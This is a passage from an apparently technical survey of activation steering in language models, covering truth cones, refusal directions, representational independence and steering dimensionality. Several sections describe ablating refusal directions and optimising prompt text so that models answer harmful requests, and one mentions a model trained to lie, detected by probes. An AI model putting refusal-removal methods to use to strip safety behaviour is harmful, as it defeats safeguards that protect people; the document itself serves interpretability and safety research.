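| Question | Unmodified model | r changes the judgement | r promotes the word "Yes" | r promotes agreement in any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
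| Is it true? (Yes/No) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false? (Yes/No) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true? (K/L) | L | K | L | K |
| Is it false? (K/L) | K | L | K | K |

Only the first row resembles the training task, and all three kinds of direction produce the same answer on it. The second row identifies a change in judgement. The letters then show whether the other directions promote a particular word or a general tendency to agree.

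Probabilities near 0 or 1 can obscure the result, so it is better to compare log-odds. Let t be log(P(Yes) / P(No)) for the question "Is it true?" and let f be the same quantity for "Is it false?". Then (t − f)/2 measures how strongly the model judges the statement to be true, and (t + f)/2 measures its bias towards "Yes". A push that adds the same amount to t and f does not change (t − f)/2.

| | P(Yes), "Is it true?" | P(Yes), "Is it false?" | Judgement, (t − f)/2 | Bias, (t + f)/2 |
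|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0 |
| r changes the judgement | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0 |
| r only promotes "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.997 | −2.2 | 3.6 |

In the last row, subtracting one probability from the other would have been misleading. The difference goes from −0.8 to about −0.2, which looks like a partial change of judgement only because the second probability was already close to 1 and had little room to rise.

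*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this design to study ten frontier models without steering them. Huang independently varied the question wording, the order of the printed options and the answer labels over 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The biases differed a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, nearly all of it due to the word and its position.

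GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the ordinary reversed-question test, at −0.08, but Huang found that it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the test used neutral letters. Biases can apparently cancel in a yes-or-no format, so the letter questions are worth including even when the reversed questions show little bias.

The order of the answer options also matters for the truth cones. The four example system prompts that Yu and colleagues list all mention "Yes" before "No", so a direction that favoured the first option would pass their test. Swapping the order in half of the prompts would detect such a direction.

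Unrelated questions with an obvious "no" answer are a weaker control than questions close to the subject of the experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used unrelated questions to check whether steering made models say "yes" to everything. Most answers stayed "no", with exceptions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", to which a steered Llama model said "yes" 11.2% of the time. Absurd questions closer to the subject got far more "yes" answers. The control questions for a truth cone should therefore be about the same cities and chemical symbols as the test.

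Negated statements test whether a direction mixes truth with grammatical form. They can't replace reversed questions, because the correct answer to the true statement "Oslo is not in Portugal" is still "Yes". Mixing truth with grammatical form is mainly a risk in early layers. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and a general truth direction explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

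An experimenter should first drop any statements that the unmodified model gets wrong in either wording, since small models may answer "Is it false?" unreliably. The experimenter should then test each edge separately, because if one edge changed the judgement and another only promoted "Yes", every mixture of the two could still pass the original test.

If the cone fails, the reversed questions can be added to the training set. The target after adding r to a false statement would then be "Yes" for one question and "No" for the other, so promoting "Yes" would no longer reduce the total loss much. Jayabahu went further with probes and drew a new pair of answer letters for every trial. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to rivals, a probe fitted only on honest answers ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards when the model lied, while a probe fitted on both honest and dishonest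 answers ranked them perfectly. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

Even a cone that passed these tests might track what the model believes rather than what is true. The two almost always coincide on easy facts. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates them using cases where the model misjudges an answer. A cone test could do the same with common misconceptions.

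### The near-zero cosines

In the Gemma 2 9B cones, Yu and colleagues report absolute cosines of 0.2 to 8.4 billionths between the later edges and the difference in means. These are millions of times smaller than expected by chance, so they probably come from a constraint in the code.

The values support this explanation because they look like rounding errors. Nine of the ten are whole multiples of 2⁻³² (about 0.23 billionths), to within one unit in the last printed digit. Computers store numbers in binary, and the usual 32-bit format produces errors of about this size when the dot product of two such vectors should be exactly zero.

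Nothing in the cone algorithm that Wollschläger and colleagues describe would cause this. For a different experiment, however, they trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and Yu and colleagues may have reused that code. Yu and colleagues promise a release on GitHub but give no link, so the source of the constraint is unconfirmed. A second table of cosines has the same near-zero values but labels the model "Qwen-2.5-9B", which is not one of the study's models.

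If the constraint was there, the later edges still seem to change the answers. In a five-dimensional cone, about seven of 64 members sampled in this way would have a cosine below 0.1 with the first edge. If only the first edge mattered, ablating those seven would do very little, and the average switching rate would be around 89% at most. The actual rate in Gemma 2 9B was 97.3%. Separate switching rates for each edge would be more direct evidence, but Yu and colleagues don't report them.

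### Why sentiment and toxicity failed

For sentiment, Yu and colleagues trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They write only that they "failed to find a meaningful concept cone". They don't specify the target answers or say whether a single direction worked, so either the search or the choice of task could have caused the failure.

One possible cause is that sentiment has two opposite poles. Removing the sentiment from a positive review should make it neutral rather than negative, so ablation may have no clear target behaviour. Refusal is easier in this respect because a model that doesn't refuse answers the request.

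Sentiment also comes in degrees. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with Angular Steering, a method that rotates activations within a plane. It attributes this to rotating every activation to the same angle, which discards differences between inputs and so suits a binary behaviour such as refusal but not the range between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and honesty. Ablation also sets every activation to the same value along a direction, so it may have the same weakness.

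The failure to find a sentiment cone could be evidence that the truth cones reflect more than a general "Yes" direction. If such a direction were enough to produce a cone, a search using questions such as "Is this review positive?" should have found one easily. This argument works only if the sentiment experiment used yes-or-no answers, which is not clear.

The toxicity search failed earlier, at the step of finding a starting direction. Yu and colleagues tried two methods, using ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. When they ablated the difference in means, the model no longer refused outright but still didn't write toxic text. The other direction came from the difference in activations between a model that produces toxic text and one that doesn't, and ablating it made the output unintelligible.

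The toxicity search lacked a working direction, which was needed to generate good target texts for training. The refusal search had also depended on generating these texts, but the truth search did not need them. The toxicity result is therefore evidence about what the method requires, but it provides almost no evidence about whether models have a toxicity cone.

The partial effect on refusal suggests that writing toxic text was a poor choice of behaviour to study in chat models, because their safety training interferes with it. Recognising toxicity would be easier to study. The model could judge whether a phrase is toxic, with one-word targets and no need to produce toxic text. The experiment would still need the same reversed questions as the truth cones.

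### Other behaviours

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trained cone for any other behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) comes fairly close. It extracted directions for several forms of sycophancy using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Adding eight directions to neutral activations recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for one form and 86% for another, but removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%.

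These directions would fail a cone's ablation test. The paper's explanation is that the model represents sycophancy in more than one way, so removing one representation leaves the others in place. Training with an ablation loss might find better directions, but if the behaviour has several sufficient causes, there may be no single direction whose ablation suppresses it.

Even for refusal, the method may suit only some cases. Wang and colleagues needed only one dimension to control safety refusals, but could not reliably control refusals in general contexts even with five-dimensional subspaces. General refusals would therefore be a hard next test for cones.

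## Testing whether the basis vectors act separately

Yu and colleagues write that several dimensions in their models "independently support" true/false judgements. Their evidence is that the edges of each cone are orthogonal and that ablating sampled members flips the answers. But orthogonality only keeps the edges from interfering at the point of intervention. Later layers can still make the effect of one edge depend on another, and they did not test for this.

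### Why right angles are not enough

Suppose r and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Ablating v from an activation x leaves the component along r as it was:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx

The next layer reads the altered activation, computes a different update from it, and may write part of that update along r.

A toy network with two numbers in its residual stream shows the effect. Let v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). One layer calculates the amount by which the sum of the two numbers exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't, and adds the result to both numbers.

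| Direction ablated | Before the layer | Update to each number | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 2 | (5, 4) |
| v | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| r | (3, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) |

Ablating v doesn't change the second number before the layer, but lowers it from 4 to 2 after the layer. Ablating r likewise lowers the first number from 5 to 3. A linear layer that copied half of one number into the other would also link them, but the threshold makes the link depend on the prompt. Starting from (1, 1), the sum never exceeds 3, so the two directions look independent.

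Experiments that add steering vectors show the same problem. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took a steering vector for one behaviour and removed, at every layer, its component along the vector for a second behaviour. Adding the remaining vector still induced the second behaviour, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in three cases. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making steering vectors orthogonal before combining them, but acknowledges that some interference remains.

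According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis assumes that concepts which don't interfere logically are orthogonal under a "causal inner product". The cone algorithm uses the ordinary dot product, and vectors that are orthogonal under the dot product may not be orthogonal under the causal inner product.

### Two orthogonal refusal directions

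Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether two orthogonal directions act separately by training a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They ran 128 harmful prompts through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer. Then they repeated the measurements for each direction with the other ablated. Ablating either direction lowered the other's cosine similarity in the later layers. In two further models, ablating an orthogonal refusal direction also strongly affected the expression of the difference-in-means direction.

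Some of this drop probably occurs because the model no longer refuses. If later layers write along the difference-in-means direction once the model is about to refuse, anything that stops the refusal will also lower the component along that direction.

### Defining representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let xₗ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let xₗ(−v) be the activation at the same layer when the experimenter ablates v there and at every earlier layer. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, for every layer l in the set,

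cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ(−v), r) and cos(xₗ, v) = cos(xₗ(−r), v)

So ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine with the activation unchanged at each layer. To find such directions, the team added a fourth term to the addition, ablation and retain losses:

L_ind = average over layers of [cos(xₗ, r) − cos(xₗ(−v), r)]² + [cos(xₗ, v) − cos(xₗ(−r), v)]²

Here v stays fixed and training changes only r. L_ind has a weight of 200 in the total loss. If each ablation shifted the other direction's cosine by 0.1 at every layer, L_ind would be 0.02 and add 4 to the loss. Shifts of 0.02 would add only 0.16.

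The loss covers the first 90% of the layers, because including the final layers constrained the model's output too much. Two directions that both control refusal must eventually affect the same words, so their effects have to overlap at some layer. The paper is inconsistent about token positions. The main text applies the loss at the last token, while the appendix averages it over all tokens of the harmful prompt.

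Cosines also depend on the length of the activation. In the toy network, ablating v halves the second number but raises the cosine with r from 0.62 to 1, because the activation then has no other component. The distortion is much smaller in a real residual stream, where removing a direction whose cosine with the activation is 0.3 raises the cosines of all orthogonal directions by about 5%. Using cosines is still reasonable, since the models rescale each activation before it enters an attention block or MLP. This rescaling can itself make the effect of one direction depend on another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that changes in the final rescaling were one reason why later parts of a model seemed to compensate for an ablated attention head.

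A low loss is easiest to reach for directions that the activations barely express. If r's cosine is only 0.02, ablating v can reduce it to zero while adding only 0.08 to the total loss, so relative changes are also worth reporting. The loss also covers only ablation on harmful prompts, so two directions that pass could still interact when an experimenter adds them. Most importantly, the loss measures how strongly the activations express a direction, not how the model uses that direction.

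### Several independent directions, each weaker

With the extra loss, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected the difference in means, and vice versa. They then trained five directions, requiring each new one to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found. All five suppressed refusal clearly better than random vectors did, but success rates fell as the search went on.

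Ablating an independent direction can stop the model from refusing a prompt even when the activations' component along the difference in means still looks like that of a prompt the model refuses. This component therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether the model refuses.

Requiring independence also greatly lowers the success rate. Wollschläger and colleagues put the first independent direction's success rate at about 36%, apparently in Gemma 2 2B. A direction trained in that model without the independence loss reached 79.9%. With a cutoff of 50%, the independent direction would not qualify as the edge of a cone.

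The team also ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each direction they added. With four directions, it overtook the rate from ablating the difference in means, and further directions brought smaller gains. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

Wollschläger and colleagues give two possible reasons why each new direction is weaker. The model may have only a few directions that contribute independently to refusal, or the growing number of constraints may make the optimisation harder.

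The design of the loss makes the second reason plausible. For each new direction, the team sums the independence loss over all the vectors that direction has to be independent of. The total weight of the independence loss therefore grows from 200 for the first direction, which has one term, to 1,000 for the fifth, which has five, while the weight of the ablation loss stays at 1. Averaging the terms instead of summing them would keep the ratio between the two weights constant.

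Results from other searches favour the first reason. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained three mutually orthogonal steering vectors for reasoning, and accuracy fell with each one. Cai and colleagues saw a modest decline over eight sets of orthogonal vectors. Orthogonality removes only one dimension per vector from a space of thousands, so it should hardly make the search harder. A simpler explanation is that a search tends to find the strongest directions first.

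A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for refusal by keeping the second to fifth directions fixed and searching again for the first under all five constraints. A strong solution must exist, because the original first direction is already independent of the others. If the new search found a much weaker direction, the optimisation would be at fault.

### From independence to distinct mechanisms

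Wollschläger and colleagues describe the improvements from ablating the directions jointly as additive. They take this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive it.

Additive effects are weak evidence for this, because orthogonal directions produce them by default. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied experiments that copy part of an activation from one run into another. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, however the experimenter chose the parts. The same reasoning works for ablation. Let g be the gradient of the model's refusal score, which gives the change in the score for a small step in any direction. Ablating two orthogonal directions b₁ and b₂ then changes the score by approximately

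−(gᵀb₁)(b₁ᵀx) − (gᵀb₂)(b₂ᵀx)

which is the sum of the two separate effects.

A single mechanism can reproduce most of the refusal results. Suppose a toy model refuses when four numbers in its residual stream add up to more than 5, and the layers before that decision pass the numbers on unchanged. The last three numbers are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 on every prompt. The first is 0 on harmless prompts and ranges from 2.5 to 7 in steps of 0.5 across ten harmful ones. The difference in means therefore lies along the first number's axis.

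| Numbers ablated | Drop in the sum | Harmful prompts no longer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Third | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1 of 10 |
| Second and third | 2.5 | 5 of 10 |
| Second, third and fourth | 3 | 6 of 10 |

Each direction is weaker than the one before, and each additional direction ablated adds a smaller effect. None of them changes another's component before the decision. But the model only compares one sum with one threshold, and the components along the last three directions carry no information about harm. Ablating those three directions just makes refusal harder to trigger.

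Something similar could happen in a real model. Ablating v changes the component along r by (rᵀv)(vᵀx), so the independence loss pushes each new direction to be nearly orthogonal to the difference in means. At the layer and token position where the experimenter computed that difference, the average component along the new direction is then almost the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

In the toy model, ablating the first number stops every refusal, so the model does not explain why ablating four independent directions together outperformed ablating the difference in means. But ablating four directions also removes more of the activation than ablating one, which could itself weaken refusal. In Winninger's replication, even ablating random directions weakened refusal in the smallest Qwen 3 model. Differences in means from different layers are a poor control for this effect because they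 probably overlap a lot. A better control would be four trained refusal directions that are orthogonal but not representationally independent.

Results for individual prompts would be more informative than overall rates. In the toy model, ablating all three numbers works on three prompts where no single ablation does. If separate mechanisms handled separate prompts, ablating each direction would work on its own group of prompts, and ablating all the directions together would work on roughly the union of those groups.

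Training can also produce directions whose effect exceeds that of the model's own signal. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying only the activation's component along one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole final activation. Most such excesses disappeared when they trained the directions to match the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The refusal losses also use cross-entropy, which rewards larger effects.

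An ablation can do this by changing a component of the activation that normally stays constant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proves that the strongest misleading directions mix an inactive part and an irrelevant part equally. If an activation has a component of 4 along the irrelevant part and 0 along the inactive part, ablating the equal mixture changes (4, 0) to (2, −2), which activates the inactive part.

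Wollschläger and colleagues have some evidence that their first independent direction is active. They added text to harmful prompts and optimised it to reduce the direction's expression. The direction's cosine similarity with the activations fell substantially, and the model answered 36% of the prompts. However, the optimisation also rewarded compliant answers directly, so the drop in expression may not have caused the compliance.

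Directions can also start out separate and lead to a shared decision. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal the system prompt. Ablating sparse autoencoder features aligned with harmful-request refusals reduced those refusals from 100% to 55% and left system-prompt refusals at 100%. Ablating features aligned with system-prompt refusals reduced those refusals to 35% and left harmful-request refusals at 95%.

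This selectivity is better evidence of separate parts than additivity is, although each group had only 10 to 20 test prompts. Khindkar and Povarova point out that it could come from two complete refusal circuits or from two detectors that feed a single circuit. They favour separate circuits because the two ablations have different effects at different depths. But two detectors could also develop at different depths, and at layer 31 ablating the features for harmful requests began to affect the other kind of prompt too, as we would expect if the detectors shared a final stage. There is no comparable evidence for the independent directions in the cone study, because the team trained them all on the same kind of prompt with the same target answers.

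### Testing the edges of a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for representationally independent directions separately from cones, and did not train the cones' basis vectors to be independent. They also don't report how ablating one basis vector of a cone affects the others, so a five-dimensional cone is not evidence of five independent directions. The team did not test whether mixtures of the independent directions work, so five such directions may not form a cone.

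The edges of the truth cones may well depend on each other. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true/false judgements in four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. Weakening the truth signal in these neurons changed the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions roughly in proportion. In models with two such neurons, slightly weakening both had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when only one neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal.

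A truth cone can be tested for such links without any training. For each true statement, the experimenter runs the model once normally and once with each edge ablated. In each run, they record the cosine between the activation and every edge that isn't ablated, at every layer. With five edges, this takes six runs per statement and gives 20 curves to compare with the normal run. Ablating random directions that remove a similar amount of the activation shows how much change to expect by chance.

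A curve that starts to drop well before the model settles on an answer suggests that one edge affects the other, while a drop that starts only afterwards may just reflect the switch from "Yes" to "No". Statements whose answer did not flip help to distinguish these cases, because a changed answer can't explain a drop there.

Another test is to apply two directions at different layers, then swap their layers and see how much the result changes. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) did this with two directions related to moral reasoning, at layers 5 and 10. Swapping them changed the result by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for random pairs. But swapping had a smaller effect for about 8 of the 100 random pairs than for the moral reasoning pair, so the evidence that the two directions act independently is much weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 implies.

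## Checking the dimension against other methods

Papers on steering use the word "dimension" for at least three quantities. The dimension of a concept cone is the largest number of orthogonal edges for which every mixture still controls the behaviour. The dimension of a steering subspace is the smallest number of directions that together give full control, so that adding another brings no improvement. Variance-based methods count the directions that account for most of the differences between activations, whether or not those directions affect the output. A claim that refusal is five-dimensional could mean any of these, and the three numbers can differ for the same behaviour in the same model.

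### A toy model with three answers

Suppose a residual stream has five numbers, and the model shows a behaviour whenever the first two add up to more than 2.2. On prompts without the behaviour, all five numbers are 0. On prompts with it, the first two are both 2, and each of the other three is either 1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common. Those three numbers reflect something like topic or length and have no effect on the behaviour.

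| Quantity | Value | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the largest cone | 2 | First two axes |
| Fewest directions for full control | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Directions for 90% of the variance among prompts with the behaviour | 3 | Last three axes |

The first two axes form a cone. Ablating either one lowers the sum from 4 to 2, and ablating a mixture of the two lowers it further. Adding any direction in the cone with α = 2.83, the length of the difference in means, raises the sum from 0 to at least 2.83. If a cone had three orthogonal edges, at least one would have a squared cosine of 1/3 or less with (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Ablating that edge would leave the sum at 2.67 or more on at least half of the prompts, so there is no three-dimensional cone.

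The direction (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives full control by itself, but it doesn't show up in the variance because the first two numbers don't change across prompts with the behaviour.

In real models, too, the directions along which activations vary most can differ from those to which the output is most sensitive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the two are geometrically distinct in a Qwen model. This is a reason for caution about *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which counts the components that explain 80% of the variance. It found that refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. The paper suggests that ablating only a few directions may miss the signal, but a variance count can't establish this without an intervention.

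Variance methods can also give much higher dimension counts. For sycophancy, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* used 100 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and 150 in Gemma 2 9B. It chose the number that best separated sycophantic from honest prompts, but the smallest number it considered was 50, so the result doesn't rule out control with one or two dimensions.

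### Three ways to build a subspace

In their work on steering dimensionality, Wang and colleagues compute the difference in activations for each pair of contrasting prompts and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix. They extract k directions from it in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from each row and finds the orthogonal directions along which the rows vary most. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does the same without subtracting the average. K-Means sorts the rows into k groups and uses the average of each group, so with k = 1 it gives the ordinary difference in means.

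PCA subtracts the average row first, which can remove the working direction. In the toy model, the average row is (2, 2, 0, 0, 0). SVD returns this direction first, because it accounts for 8/11 of the rows' total squared length. PCA returns only the last three axes, which control nothing. K-Means with two groups could return (2, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1, 0, 0), both of which have a cosine of 0.94 with the working direction.

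*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports much the same for real steering vectors. Without centring, the first component almost coincided with the difference in means. Adding more components tended to leave side-effect predictions unchanged or make them worse.

PCA can still find a useful direction if the pairs differ in how far they move along it. For instance, some harmful prompts may produce a stronger refusal signal than others, which would make the refusal direction also a direction of high variance.

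### One dimension for safety refusals

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality by how control changes with the size of the subspace. Let S(k) be the share of responses in which a k-dimensional subspace has the intended effect and the text stays coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

for both addition and ablation. Control grows up to t dimensions and then saturates.

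For addition with PCA or SVD directions, the first condition should hold almost automatically, because the larger subspace contains the smaller one and a thorough search can always give the extra direction a coefficient of zero. Saturation is more informative but isn't sufficient, because useless directions would saturate immediately at a score of zero. The definition therefore also requires reliable control, though it doesn't set a minimum score.

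The experiments, from October 2026, used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each test used 50 prompts, with three sampled responses per prompt. For addition, the team used validation prompts to choose the layer and coefficients. For ablation, they removed the whole subspace in the middle third of the layers.

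One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Adding a single direction on harmless prompts induced refusal almost as well as adding several, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusal on harmful prompts. This still worked when the prompt also told the model to decline harmful requests.

Several different directions did about equally well. K-Means, SVD and PCA all produced subspaces that controlled refusal in Qwen2.5 3B, but only K-Means and SVD did in Llama 3.1 8B. PCA may have failed in Llama because centring removed most of the refusal signal, though Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

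The one-dimensional result is what we would expect from the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues reported, because each direction in a cone has to control the behaviour by itself.

This argument assumes that both measurements use the same standard of success. If every member of a cone suppressed refusal on 70% of prompts and a two-dimensional subspace did so on 95%, the cone would pass a 50% cutoff while the steering dimensionality would be at least 2.

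However, the results of Wang and colleagues are not strong evidence for a cone, because the K-Means and SVD directions may be nearly parallel, and any direction that works well has neighbours that also work. An experimenter could connect the two findings by making the directions orthogonal and testing whether each one, and every mixture with non-negative coefficients, still controls refusal.

### Refusal on instruction

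A model can also refuse a harmless question because of an instruction in its prompt to refuse everything. To study this kind of refusal, Wang and colleagues had each model write refusing and helpful responses to harmless questions, and took the differences in activation at the end of those responses. Even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control these refusals.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the K-Means subspaces mostly stopped improving after three dimensions, but ablation remained ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablation changed whether the model refused, but it also made the text much less coherent. The subspaces for safety refusals helped little in either model, which suggests the two kinds of refusal depend on at least partly different directions.

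Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry. That is possible, but the experiments also took the safety directions from prompts, before the model had written anything, and the general directions from finished responses. An activation at the end of a refusal may reflect the text the model has just written more than its decision to refuse. The ablation also stopped two-thirds of the way through the model, so later layers could have restored the signal.

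Training the directions for control might also reduce the number needed. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives an example from another task, where a model must choose between an object's properties in reality and in a picture. In Qwen2.5 3B, copying a random direction from one run into another switched the answer 58% of the time, and hand-built directions did no better. One trained direction switched it 88% of the time, two switched it 97% of the time, and four gave full control. The failure of five untrained dimensions therefore doesn't show that a behaviour needs more than five.

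### The dimension of a change made by training

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how many directions safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to handle harmful requests disguised by various jailbreak methods, and recorded activations before and after. They fitted a linear map, Wx + b, that predicts the new activation from the old one. Applying SVD to W − I, where I is the identity matrix, gives orthogonal directions ordered by the size of the change.

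Their effective rank is the smallest number r of directions that accounts for a chosen share τ of the total:

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

Here σ₁, …, σₙ are the singular values, which give the size of the change for each direction. If they were 5, 2 and 1, the effective rank would be 1 for τ = 80%, 2 for 90% and 3 for 99%, so an effective rank can't be interpreted without its threshold.

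After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the rank kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied outputs. Their appendix supports this, since it says supervised fine-tuning trained the model to label prompts safe or unsafe. One direction near the output could easily be enough to represent a choice between two labels.

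The dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. Removing the sixth-largest direction at layer 14 stopped refusals of only one type of disguised request.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much the directions at layer 14 contribute to the dominant one at layer 25. The largest scored 0.52. A direction that responds to hypothetical framing scored −0.11, so it slightly reduced the refusal signal, and two others scored about 0.09. The smaller directions therefore seem to adjust a main signal.

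A direction that affects only one type of prompt can't be an edge of a general refusal cone, because ablating it leaves most refusals in place. It still adds to the effective rank if training changed it enough. The effective rank also excludes anything the model could already do before fine-tuning, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be used to check a cone found in the original model.

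The directions that training changed had cosines near zero with the usual refusal direction. Pan and colleagues suggest that the usual direction combines many separate features. Near-zero cosines are compatible with this, since an equal mixture of 100 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. But unrelated directions would also have cosines near zero. Summing the squared cosines would distinguish the two cases, because the total would be close to 1 for a mixture and to zero for unrelated directions.

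### Faster searches for a refusal subspace

The faster method in Winninger's July 2026 paper uses a non-linear classifier f. It averages the outer product of the classifier's gradient with itself over all harmful and harmless prompts:

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. Ranking directions this way avoids the main weakness of variance methods, because a direction with high variance that is unrelated to harm gets a low rank. But the method measures the classifier's sensitivity, and the model's refusals may depend on other directions.

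The paper also tests a simpler method, which groups harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference-in-means direction for each group and keeps the least similar directions. Winninger had described this method in a forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* (2025), where the topic directions had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with each other.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts answered after removing 1, 3 and 5 directions. The last three columns show the smallest of these direction counts at which the share reaches 50%, including for the trained cones.

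| Model | Topic groups (%) | Classifier (%) | Fewest, trained cone | Fewest, topic groups | Fewest, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62, 74, 74 | 77, 75, 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 75, 79, 79 | 73, 72, 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45, 63, 91 | 52, 83, 92 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2, 22, 37 | 20, 62, 73 | None | None | 3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0, 9, 12 | 6, 17, 19 | Not tested | None | None |

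The methods agree on the two models that are easiest to control and disagree on the 4B and 8B models. Changing the criterion would also change the estimated dimensions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier's success rate rises from 75% with three directions to 96% with five, so by the saturation rule it may need five or more. The trained cone levels off at 72% with three. A difference like this between methods reflects the quality of the directions more than the model's geometry.

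The first direction accounts for most of the effect on refusal. When Winninger removed the classifier's other directions but kept the first, the effect was much smaller. The method also removes the later directions only partly, in proportion to their eigenvalues, so removing "five directions" is a milder intervention than fully removing a five-dimensional span.

The paper estimates that the classifier takes about 5 × 10⁹ operations, compared with about 10¹⁸ for a cone search, but the first figure covers only one step of the classifier's training. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on a thousand short prompts to collect the activations already takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations, so the cone search takes closer to ten thousand times as many operations as the classifier. This fits the reported running times of seconds for the classifier and hours for the cone search.

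Winninger leaves open how the classifier's subspace relates to those from other methods. These subspaces can be compared using the same measure that compares an edge with the span of another training run. Averaging this measure over the basis vectors of one subspace gives its overlap with another of equal size. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* uses this overlap to compare concepts, and reports about 0.34 between sentiment and depression and about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning.

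A high overlap doesn't guarantee a similar effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) identified a small subspace that a model's choice of answer letter is sensitive to. The part of a steering vector inside this subspace had a much stronger effect than a random vector in it. In the side-effect study, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction was almost uncorrelated with how much that vector changed refusal (correlations of −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02 in three models). Comparing two cones therefore requires both geometric and behavioural measurements.

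### Conceptors

Ablating a subspace removes its directions completely and leaves all others unchanged, so the experimenter must decide which directions to include. A conceptor is a matrix that scales directions by varying amounts. Postmus and Abreu (2024) applied conceptors to language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* and described a conceptor as a "soft projection".

Let R be the average of xxᵀ over a set of activations, which records how much they extend in each direction. The conceptor is

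C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a is a setting called the aperture. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue σ, multiplying by C scales the activation by

γ = σ / (σ + a⁻²)

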